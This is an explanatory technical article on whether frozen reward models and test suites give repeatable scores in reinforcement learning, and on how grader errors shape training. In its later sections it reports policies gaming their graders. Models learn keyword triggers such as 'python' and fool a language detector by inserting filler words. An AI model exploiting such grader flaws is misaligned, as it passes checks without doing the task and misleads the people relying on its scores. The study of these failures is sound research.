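# Whether a frozen learned reward model is as deterministic as a test suite

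## What the graders are and what it means for a score to be repeatable

Large language models are first trained to predict text. Much of their later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, an automatic grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. There are too many answers for people to score by hand. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from DeepSeek, describes a run on about 144,000 mathematics questions with 64 answers to each, or about nine million scores for one pass through the questions.

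The grader may be a program, such as one that runs tests on submitted code, or a neural network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. A network whose weights have stopped changing is a fixed calculation, so it should return very nearly the same score whenever it receives the same text. Engineers usually call the program deterministic and the network noisy. If the network's scores are in fact this repeatable, calling it noisy misdescribes the risk, because random errors tend to average out over many answers, while a grader that makes the same mistake every time also rewards it every time.

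### One turn of the training loop

In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. Each training step starts with a prompt, such as a programming problem. The policy produces several complete outputs, which differ because software draws each word at random from the probabilities the policy assigns. The grader scores every output, and an update then adjusts the policy's weights to make the words of high-scoring outputs more probable and those of low-scoring outputs less probable. Unlike training by imitation, which raises the probability of someone else's words, reinforcement learning maximises the expected score of the model's own outputs, as *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) explains.

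Many recent runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. GRPO compares each output with the others for the same prompt. If a group of G outputs has scores r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of output i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

and, when the grader scores only finished outputs, the update applies that one number to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the output. Suppose the policy writes four programs and only the first passes its tests, so the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The first program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58.

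Under this formula, the policy learns nothing from a group if all four programs pass or all four fail, because every score equals the mean. Adding ten points to every score would not change the advantages, so a grader affects training only through the differences between the scores it gives to outputs for the same prompt. The formula doesn't account for whether a score is correct, so if the first program is wrong but the tests miss the bug, it still gets an advantage of +1.73.

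### What goes into each grader and what comes out

A *test suite* grades a submitted program by running it on a set of inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. The program passes or fails, and the training software turns that into 1 or 0. Somebody has to choose the inputs. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), which describes how DeepSeek made its R1 model, covers 7,655 competition problems whose official tests are not public. For these, DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate test inputs. The company then used known-correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and kept the tests that caught known-wrong submissions. The resulting list of inputs is finite, so a wrong program passes if it is right on all of them.

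A *scalar reward model* is a neural network that reads a prompt and an output and returns one number. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual construction, which attaches a small linear layer with a single output to a language model. The language model is a transformer, the type of network behind most current systems. It turns the text into a list of numbers, its hidden state at the last token. The linear layer multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds the products. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives this as r(x, y) = wᵀh(x, y), where x is the prompt, y the output, h the hidden state and w the weights of the linear layer.

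The training data are pairs of outputs to the same prompt, with a mark on the one that a person (or sometimes another model) preferred. Training uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons in which the probability that output a beats output b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

The loss is −log P for the output that people chose. If the network scores the chosen output 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, P falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so training adjusts the weights more. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. This doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group mean anyway.

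Training the network involves randomness. Examples arrive in random order, the linear layer starts from random weights, and some networks use *dropout*, which sets a random selection of internal values to zero at each training step. Engineers switch dropout off for scoring. The network then computes a number from the text in a single forward pass, a series of multiplications, additions and other fixed functions with no random steps.

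An *LLM judge* is a language model that follows written instructions to grade an output. It receives the instructions, the prompt and the output, then writes text from which software extracts a verdict or score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) classes this as a generative reward model. In one prompt, DeepSeek instructs the judge to answer the question itself, compare two assistants' answers with its own, explain the comparison, and end with one of five labels ranging from A being significantly better to B being significantly better. The judge usually generates this text by sampling word by word, which is also why a policy's outputs differ. A different word early in the explanation can change the rest of it and the final label, so the judge can give the same output two different verdicts even though its weights are as fixed as the reward model's.

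The randomness here comes from sampling, not from the neural network. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a generative grader whose score is the probability the language model assigns to a preference label. If the software reads that probability directly, it doesn't need to sample, and a prompted language model becomes a fixed function too.

### The usual contrast and the trouble with it

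Verma states the common view that a program returns the same score every time and that a policy cannot flatter it as it can flatter a learned scorer. Other writers go further. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives "absence of reward model error" as the key advantage of a deterministic checker. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that, because every reward in its training run is verifiable, the GRPO advantage reflects genuine task quality and not a learned proxy. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) find that researchers have widely assumed such rewards are hard to game, and they cite one paper that calls exact-match grading unhackable.

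Verma's sentence makes two claims, and the claim that scores stay the same does not distinguish a program from a frozen reward model. A model is *frozen* if its weights, prompt template and settings stay unchanged throughout the training run. The reward function r(x, y) takes only a prompt x and an output y, with no random number as an input. It therefore gives the same prompt and output the same score every time, apart from small differences in computer arithmetic whose size has to be measured.

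People who call reward models noisy may be thinking of the training data. Lambert notes that the Bradley-Terry model treats observed preferences as a noisy reflection of underlying quality. Two annotators can disagree about the same pair, and either can make a mistake. But this noise enters only during training, after which the weights are fixed, including any errors learned from the data. If the network has learned to overrate some stock phrase, it will overrate that phrase every time it grades.

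The claim about flattery concerns whether a score is right, and even advocates of programs concede that a program's score can be wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that programs have no reward model error, but it allows one failure mode, in which the policy finds solutions that pass the check without being correct. That is a large exception, since people worry about the same failure with a learned scorer. Verma warns that a verifiable reward can still be gamed, and reports a run in which the training score held at 0.50 while exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

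### Four properties behind the word "noisy"

A grader is repeatable, or "deterministic" in the sense used here, if it returns the same score when it grades the same output again. This can be checked without knowing the right answer. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports such a check, in which an LLM judge regraded ten fixed solutions ten times each. The paper treats repeatability separately from the judge's agreement with human annotators.

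*Accuracy* is agreement with the *true reward*, the score that a grader without errors would give. The target is the same for every kind of grader. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), for example, treats both scalar reward models and LLM judges as approximations to one hidden function that gives the quality of each output. Programs also make errors. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) considers a model that must say whether a Python function is correct or buggy. Tests can prove that a function is buggy but not that it is correct, so a reward based on tests rewards the answer "correct" every time the function has a bug that the tests miss. Gupta and Joshi cite a cruder error from an audit of mathematics checkers, one of which accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

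The invented scores below show how much a grader's repeatability can differ from its accuracy. Two graders each score the same four outputs twice, on a question whose right answer is 1/2.

| Output | True reward | Frozen model, first time | Frozen model, second time | Sampled judge, first time | Sampled judge, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, written "1/2" | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
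| B: right, written "0.5" | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C: wrong, with a confident last line | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| D: wrong, no last line | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The frozen model's scores repeat exactly, but GRPO turns them into advantages of +1.13, −0.85, +0.85 and −1.13, so an update on this group makes the right answer B less likely and the wrong answer C more likely. The sampled judge gives every output a different score the second time, but both times it scores the two right answers above the group mean and the two wrong ones below. Choosing between these graders only by whether their scores repeat would therefore select the worse one here.

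Outputs A and B also show a failure of *invariance*, which means giving equal scores to equally good rewordings. They are the same answer, but the frozen model scores them 0.9 and 0.2. Ordinary programs that follow fixed rules can fail this way too. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on about half of the rewrites. Zang and colleagues argue that a learned reward model can do very well on a clean test set but worse when a prompt contains typos or an output arrives in a different format. For each of ten kinds of alteration, they test whether changing the text systematically lowers the model's confidence in the better output of a pair.

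A grader that was always right would also be repeatable and invariant, but a grader can have both properties and still be useless, for example if it gives every output 0.5.

A grader is *stationary* if it remains the same function throughout training. *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant of GRPO that deliberately changes the grader. It retrains the reward model on the policy's recent outputs, mixing in 10% of older data, and then continues training the policy against the new version. Such a grader can be entirely repeatable between retrainings, but the same text may score differently after each one. A test suite also stops being stationary if someone adds a test during training.

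DeepSeek retrained its reward model because the old one might no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. This can happen even if the grader still gives every old text the same score, because the policy can start producing new texts that the grader scores much less accurately. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that worked without reference answers. The share of wrong outputs it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them got stronger.

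## How repeatable frozen reward models and test suites are when measured

Frozen reward models and test suites both fall short of perfect repeatability, for largely unrelated reasons. A frozen reward model takes no random number as an input, but its scores can still vary because computers round during the calculation. A test suite usually depends much less on rounding, but it runs a program inside an operating system, with a clock and sometimes a network connection, and these can differ between runs.

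### Where variation can enter a forward pass

To score an output, software puts the prompt and the output into the reward model's template and splits the text into tokens. It usually grades several outputs together as a *batch*, adding filler tokens, called padding, to make them equally long. This text handling gives the same result every time unless someone changes the software, its settings or the padding. But the network then computes the score in layers, mostly by adding up thousands of products, and the total can depend on the order of addition.

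The order matters because computers store *floating-point* numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits. A computer that kept only three digits would give 1250 for 1230 + 23.4, losing the last 3.4. In the September 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab shows that in ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The company also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

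Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large neural networks, add numbers in parallel on many cores, but they can still give repeatable results. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU, all the results were bit-for-bit identical. GPU libraries mostly fix the order in which cores combine their partial sums, and a language model's forward pass normally has no step that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. So the unpredictable order in which cores finish usually doesn't explain varying outputs, though people often blame it.

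Batch size does change the order of addition. Engineers write *kernels*, the small programs that carry out one operation on a GPU, to keep all the cores busy. With a large batch, each core can compute complete sums for its own share of the texts. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among different cores and add up the partial totals at the end. The products are the same, but the rounding happens in different places.

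A kernel is *batch-invariant* if its result for one text doesn't depend on which other texts, or how many, the GPU processes with it, and standard kernels don't meet this condition. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a large matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, and the two results for that row differed by up to 1,669.25. The test was artificial, with entries between −1,000 and 1,000 and products close to plus and minus a million that mostly cancel, so the figure is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a trained network. Each of the two calculations gives exactly the same result when repeated.

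On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests, so the variation in results looks random to any one user. In a training run, the other texts in a batch are the policy's other outputs. Their number and lengths can change from step to step, so if the reward model scored the same text twice, the two batches would probably differ.

Tiny numerical differences between runs can change generated text much more than they change a single score. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model always choosing the most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Each new token depends on the text before it, so one changed token can lead to many more. A scalar reward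 model writes no text, so differences can't grow this way. An LLM judge does write text, so it can have this problem even when it doesn't sample. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, gave 3,380 benchmark questions to a small language model that also always chose the most probable token. Restarting the software changed the text of 24.56% of the answers and the right-or-wrong grade of 1.38%.

### How far the scores move

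The number format strongly affects how far a score moves. The 32-bit format fp32 keeps about seven significant decimal digits, while bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use because it is faster, keeps two to three. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.01 apart near 2, and 0.125 apart between 16 and 32. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared formats over 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The probability of a model's most likely token varied most in bfloat16 and hardly at all in fp32.

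Of the well-studied models, text classifiers are the most similar to scalar reward models, since many also compute a score in one forward pass. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and changed one serving condition at a time. When nothing changed, repeated runs gave bit-identical scores on each combination of hardware and software they tried. In fp32, changing the batch size flipped no predicted labels in 226,104 comparisons and changed probabilities by less than 0.00001. In bfloat16, changing the batch size moved one probability by 56.7 percentage points.

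That is the worst case in a large experiment, and rounding flipped labels only where the two leading classes were nearly tied. But a reinforcement learning run uses the scores themselves, so a stable label is not enough. Kasa and colleagues found many cases in which the probability changed even though the label stayed the same.

The largest effect they found came from padding, not rounding. Changing the amount of padding altered about 10% of predicted labels, all of them in models based on GPT-2, an older language model. These models were padded on the left and gave each token a learned position code based on its place in the padded text. More padding therefore changed the code of every real token, and so changed the network's input. Left padding changed no labels in Qwen3, a newer model that encodes the distances between tokens. Whether padding has to stay fixed therefore depends on the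 design of the reward model.

Two studies of other models suggest how bfloat16 jitter is distributed. *Factorized Context Attention* (Eltahir, Eyad and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of batch shape on the scores that Qwen3-4B, a general language model and not a reward model, gives to the options of multiple-choice questions about novels. Each score is the log-odds of an option against the answer "unsure". Processing eight sequences at a time instead of one changed the scores by a median of 0.25 and at most 1.75. It also changed five or six of the 225 answers, depending on how the researchers read out the answer. When they repeated the same batches for 11 questions, no scores changed.

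*ChainCheck* (2026), which evaluates models that score whether evidence is sufficient, reports that adding new records unintentionally changed some of the old records' scores. The software sorted records by length and packed them into batches, so the new records changed the batches of the old ones. Of 8,856 old scores, 82.7% stayed identical to the last bit. The order of two scores flipped in 17 of 2,214 pairs (0.77%), always where the scores were less than 0.001 apart. However, one record's score moved by 0.992, a rare large change that an average would hide.

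Low precision can also erase differences between scores. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) studied rerankers, models that score how relevant a document is to a query, and found that bfloat16 gave identical scores to many documents that a more precise format would have distinguished. Running only the final scoring step in higher precision removed most of these ties with little extra computation.

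### The RewardBench study

Direct measurements on reward models are scarcer and older. RewardBench is a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the answer people preferred above the one they rejected. After a user reported that its software gave one model an accuracy of 42.9%, 47.6% or 48.0% depending on whether the batch size was 1, 2 or 3, its developers investigated. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes what they found in the reward models of that time. These are the results for a strong model that they considered correctly implemented, on 985 pairs of answers:

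| Batch size | Accuracy | Mean score of preferred answers | Mean score of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.4% | 4.246 | 1.602 |
| 5 | 77.1% | 4.249 | 1.611 |
| 20 | 77.6% | 4.237 | 1.607 |

The mean scores change by about 0.01, while individual scores have a standard deviation of about 3. Yet accuracy differs by 11 pairs between batch sizes 1 and 20, so at least 11 pairs changed order. Either those pairs had almost equal scores, or some scores moved much further than the means and the movements cancelled. The published figures don't show which. Interconnects expected models that separate good and bad answers more widely to be less sensitive. But the accuracy of an older model, whose means were less than a third as far apart, also changed by about one percentage point. This doesn't support the idea, though two models are too few to refute it.

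Some of the largest discrepancies came from software errors rather than rounding. The developers put five copies of the same text into one batch and got scores of −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57. The software library had never properly implemented batches for that type of network, and it gave no warning. A correctly working model gave all five copies −1.1133. In another model, the software cut off the end of long texts, including the token where the model should have produced its score.

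Using the wrong chat template changed scores more than changing the batch size did. For one model, the mean score of preferred answers was about 3.6 with the correct template and 2.7 with an incorrect one, while changing the batch size moved it by no more than about 0.01 with either template. A wrong template that stays in place for a whole training run doesn't make a grader less repeatable, because it distorts the scores in the same way throughout. Zang and colleagues note that published reward models differ in how they carry out the forward pass, and used each model's official default settings where there were any.

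More recent papers tend to assume that scalar models are repeatable. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) calls ArmoRM, an ordinary scalar model, deterministic in evaluation mode and reports a single run for it. Unlike the usual scalar model, the paper's own reward models draw random samples to produce each score, so it reports ten runs for them. The standard deviations of their average benchmark results were 0.18 and 0.10 points.

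### What exact repetition costs

Engineers can remove the effect of the batch by using kernels that always add numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab used such kernels to generate 1,000 answers about Feynman, and all of them were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the company's first version of the kernels took 55 seconds for a job that the standard software finished in 26, and an improved version took 42.

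The slowdown from batch-invariant kernels has since shrunk. According to *CoRun* (2026), which proposes padding as an alternative, the widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang have adopted these kernels. Rane measured a slowdown of about 4% in vLLM, though on a GPU shared with other jobs. With the kernels in use, restarting the software or reordering the questions changed none of the 3,380 answers. Kasa and colleagues found almost no slowdown for single texts, but large batches of classifier inputs took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as usual.

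Even with batch-invariant kernels, a model's results depend on its number format. When Rane stored part of the model's working memory in an 8-bit format, 3.91% of the grades changed despite these kernels. A reward model is therefore fully frozen only if its number format stays the same along with its weights and template. Switching to a smaller format during a run slightly changes the grader.

### Why the same code can pass and then fail

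A test is *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same version of the code. This can happen because two threads finish in a different order, the test does not wait long enough for a reply, or the program lists the items of an unordered collection in a new order. A test may also need a website that is temporarily down, or pass only if another test has run first. The code under test may be correct in all these cases.

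In *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?*, Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026) report that 2% to 4% of tests are flaky in datasets whose creators identified flaky tests by running them repeatedly. The creators often chose projects already known for flaky tests, so the share elsewhere may be lower. In one of these datasets, 10,000 runs did not reveal every flaky test. Gültekin and colleagues also studied 86 flaky tests that exercised whole applications, and could work out the cause from the test code and logs for only 42% of them.

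A small failure rate per test matters more when a solution has to pass many tests. If each of 100 tests independently fails at random once in a thousand runs, a correct solution fails the suite 9.5% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰).

People who build training sets therefore try to remove unreliable tasks in advance. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to repair software and kept only tasks whose results were consistent over three runs. This discarded 6.8% of the candidates from SWE-Gym, a collection of repair tasks from real software projects. They also provided local copies of software packages and replayed recorded website responses so that the tests depended less on the network.

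Checking whether three runs agree catches only the least repeatable tasks. A task that fails with probability p gives three identical outcomes with probability p³ + (1 − p)³, so one that fails half the time passes the check 25% of the time, and one that fails 1% of the time passes 97% of the time. Finding rarer failures takes far more runs. Gültekin and colleagues calculate that 500 runs have a 99.3% chance of showing at least one failure in a test that fails 1% of the time.

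### Re-running old evaluations

Isolated tests of short programs can be extremely stable. Rane reran 421 model-written programs in a fresh container (a sealed-off environment with its own files and libraries) without network access, and no verdict changed. These programs solved small, self-contained exercises, so they had little chance to depend on anything outside the container.

Tests of whole software projects can vary in more ways. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reran 1,929 archived evaluations from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding system that keeps the versions that do well on tests. They ran each evaluation three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of one core, to see whether a slower machine would change the verdicts. Only two evaluations gave inconsistent verdicts across the three four-core runs.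 Those two were also the only ones whose majority verdict changed on the slower machine, and both involved the same task.

The new runs differed from the archived verdicts more often than from one another. In 23 cases (1.19%), all six new runs gave the opposite of the archived verdict. In seven of these, someone had revised the list of required tests since the original run. Another nine needed a web address that the isolated containers couldn't reach. The researchers didn't find the cause of the other seven, which all involved one task and didn't recur on a second computer.

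They then rebuilt the *images*, the stored files from which containers start, and this changed 16 majority verdicts (0.83%) even though the solutions were identical. In eight of the 16 cases, the test-running program also behaved differently or the suite differed in whether it finished. A test suite's results can therefore change when the libraries and tools around it change. None of these changes affected which version of the system ranked first, because the leading version was ahead by 13 tasks.

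Isolating the test environment makes tests more repeatable but can introduce errors. For 11 tasks, Ding and colleagues cut off the network and supplied only the packages that the reference solution needed. The reference solutions all passed. But of 15 other solutions that the official tests had accepted, six failed all three runs, then passed all three once they had the package versions they needed. A test suite can therefore make the same mistake on every run, just as a frozen reward model can. The researchers selected the tasks for this risk, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

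### When a tiny difference changes the training update

The effect of a 0.01 jitter depends on the other scores in the group. Suppose a policy writes four equally good answers that should all score 2, but rounding changes the scores to 2.01, 1.99, 2.01 and 1.99. GRPO subtracts the mean, 2.00, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.01, so the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. The policy should learn nothing from this group, but the jitter makes the update as strong as if two answers had been right and two wrong.

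If two answers deserve a score of 3 and two deserve 2, the same jitter has a negligible effect. The scores are 3.01, 2.99, 2.01 and 1.99, which give advantages of +1.02, +0.98, −0.98 and −1.02, compared with +1, +1, −1 and −1 without jitter. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the jitter among tied answers. Li and colleagues write the GRPO advantage without that division, which would give the tied group advantages of only +0.01 and −0.01.

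A difference of 0.02 between equally good answers could come from the reward model's learned preferences rather than from rounding. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model's score as the answer's true quality, rescaled, plus an error term. The paper calls this term noise but notes that it is a function of the prompt and the answer. If the error is always smaller than half a step in quality, the model ranks every better answer above every worse one but can still give equally good answers different scores. Grading the same four answers again in batches of other sizes would help distinguish rounding from learned preferences, because rounding would often favour different answers in different batches, while a learned preference for certain wordings would mostly favour the same ones.

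Test suites handle ties better than reward models, because four passing programs all score exactly 1 and get an advantage of zero. But when a flaky test changes a verdict, the score changes by the largest possible amount. If one of four correct programs fails by accident, its advantage is −1.73 and the others get +0.58. In a group of 64 correct programs, a single accidental failure gets −7.9. A frozen reward model's scores usually jitter by small amounts, and more often than a flaky suite changes a verdict.

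Which grader is more repeatable therefore depends on how people run it. With unchanged batches, or with batch-invariant kernels on the same hardware and software, a frozen reward model should give exactly the same score each time. The evidence for this comes mainly from classifiers and general language models, but a scalar reward model uses the same operations. Under those conditions, the reward model is more repeatable than a test suite that depends on timing, a network or changing packages. With ordinary kernels, bfloat16 numbers and changing batches, a suite of simple tests in a sealed container is more repeatable. For large software projects under ordinary conditions, the studies don't clearly show which is more repeatable.

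The rates of change reported in *ChainCheck* and by Ding and colleagues are not directly comparable. *ChainCheck* reports that 0.77% of pairs of scores changed order after a change of batch, while Ding and colleagues report that 0.83% of pass-or-fail verdicts changed after they rebuilt their images with changed software. Neither study used a random sample of the graders that people train against.

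## How a scoring error becomes a learned behaviour

A grader's errors affect the policy only through weight updates, which average over many scored outputs. Whether the policy learns a behaviour from an error depends on how much of the error remains after averaging.

### What the average update depends on

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes output y, and let m(y) be the average score that y would get if the grader scored the same text many times. The policy's expected score is the sum of π(y) · m(y) over all possible outputs. Reinforcement learning moves the weights in the direction that raises this sum fastest, which is the gradient

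gradient = Σ π(y) · m(y) · ∇log π(y)

where ∇log π(y) is the direction in which the weights must move to make y more probable. No computer can add up every possible output, so the software samples some, multiplies each one's ∇log π(y) by the score it received, and takes the average.

Suppose the score is m(y) + e, where e is an error that the grader draws afresh each time and that averages zero for every output. The extra term e · ∇log π(y) also averages zero, so the expected update stays the same and only its variance grows. If e has a standard deviation of 0.5, its average over 10,000 outputs has a standard deviation of about 0.005. If the grader instead always overrates a certain phrase by 0.05, the average error over 10,000 outputs with that phrase is still 0.05.

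The expected update therefore depends on the grader only through m(y), its mean score for output y. A judge that scores an output 0 half the time and 1 half the time produces the same average policy update as a frozen model that always scores it 0.5.

This holds if the software only subtracts the group mean from the scores, but not if it also divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. With that division, noise that averages zero can change the direction of an update if it is lopsided enough. Take a group of two outputs. Output A always scores 0.5. Output B scores 0.4 nine times in ten and 2.4 otherwise, so its average is 0.6 and the update should favour it. But in a group of two, GRPO's division turns any difference in score into advantages of +1 and −1. A gets +1 in 90% of groups and B in only 10%, so the expected update favours A.

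### Random errors and the factor J

With pass-or-fail scores, random errors are easier to describe. Let a be the false-positive rate, the chance that the grader accepts a wrong output, and b the false-negative rate, the chance that it rejects a correct one. If these chances are the same for all wrong outputs and all correct outputs, a correct output scores 1 − b on average and a wrong one scores a. In one formula,

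expected score = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

When GRPO subtracts the group mean, the constant a disappears, leaving the true reward multiplied by J = 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the policy improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative.

For example, if a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, correct outputs average 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2. The gap, J, is 0.7 instead of 1, so without GRPO's division the policy would learn at 70% of the normal speed. With the division, Rad and colleagues find that the gap in advantages is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy scores. When half the outputs are correct, this gap is 1.41 with the errors and 2 without them, or about 70%. When 90% are correct, it is 1.86 with the errors and 3.33 without them, or 56%. The percentage falls because the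 errors keep the scores spread out even when nearly all the outputs are right, so GRPO divides by a larger number.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems and flipping test verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8% of validation problems before training. After 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs for each setting, it solved these shares:

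| False-positive rate a | False-negative rate b | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The two settings with J = 0.3 have different outcomes, which the spread of the scores, σ, may explain. At 12.8% accuracy, J/σ is about 1.56 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 when they are all false positives, because a grader that accepts most wrong answers produces much more varied scores. The collapse at J = −0.1 is steeper than expected for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suspect that overlong answers contributed, since the software cut them off and scored them 0.

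In their theory, random errors with a positive J change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. The runs were too short to confirm this, and the result depends on the training method. Many runs add a *KL penalty*, which penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that with this penalty, random errors leave the policy with strictly lower final accuracy, because they weaken the reward but not the penalty.

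Policies can tolerate a lot of random error in practice. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they made a new random draw and, with probability p, inverted every test result for its group of 16 programs. This reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, apart from small complications such as a formatting penalty that they did not invert. The average test score late in training was 0.890 without errors. It fell by less than one percentage point for p up to 20%, by 2.0 points at 30% and by 8.4 at 40%. At 50%, where J is zero, it fell to 0.355, with very large differences between runs. The estimates are quite uncertain even at moderate error rates, and at 20% the data are compatible with a loss of 2.9 points.

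The pattern of the errors also mattered. Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 0.864 when they flipped 10% of programs individually and 0.891 when they flipped whole groups, though only two runs used individual flips. The model being trained matters too. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that error rate (J = 0.4).

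All of this assumes that the grader's errors are random. El Mansouri and colleagues write the score as a function of the prompt, the output and a random number independent of both. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, likewise treat the grader as a random channel with two error rates, and correct the updates for them. A frozen reward model or an ordinary test suite has no such random number. El Mansouri and colleagues' own motivating example, though, is a judge that accepts wrong solutions containing a persuasive stock phrase, an error tied to the output. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments don't cover persistent blind spots.

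### Errors tied to what the policy writes

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compares the two kinds of error. It calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. A systematic error is a function of the prompt and output, such as accepting any output that contains a certain keyword. The rate of random errors stays constant during training, while the rate of systematic errors can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them.

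The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, for example 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check the answer exactly, so the researchers always knew the true reward. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each of up to 500 updates used four answers to each of 64 new problems. In each run they planted one kind of error in the grader:

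- random false positives or false negatives, at rates of 20% and 50%
- rejection of correct answers that contained a common marker for displayed formulas, or of those that lacked it
- acceptance of wrong answers close to the right one, with a relative error below 0.1 or below 1
- acceptance of every answer that contained a chosen word, either "Certainly" or "python"

They then tested each trained model on 500 new problems, with 16 answers per problem. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of answers that were correct.

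| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| 20% random false positives | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| 50% random false positives | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| 20% random false negatives | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| 50% random false negatives | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers with the formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects answers without the formula marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
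| Accepts relative errors below 0.1 | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts relative errors below 1 | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Qwen lost 3.4 points when the grader accepted half of all wrong answers at random, and 21.3 points when the grader always accepted answers with a harmless opening word. OLMo was more sensitive to random errors, and lost 13.5 points when the grader rejected half of its correct answers. In both models, systematic false positives did much more harm than random errors. The same pattern appeared with two other training algorithms, three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

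Systematic false negatives did less damage because the policy could avoid them and still had to be right to get a reward. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every correct answer written in English, so it rejected nearly all correct answers at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language-detection software misclassify its text. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual. However, a policy cannot avoid an error that depends only on the prompt. If a grader rejected every answer to one type of question, all the scores in those groups would be equal and the policy would learn nothing from them.

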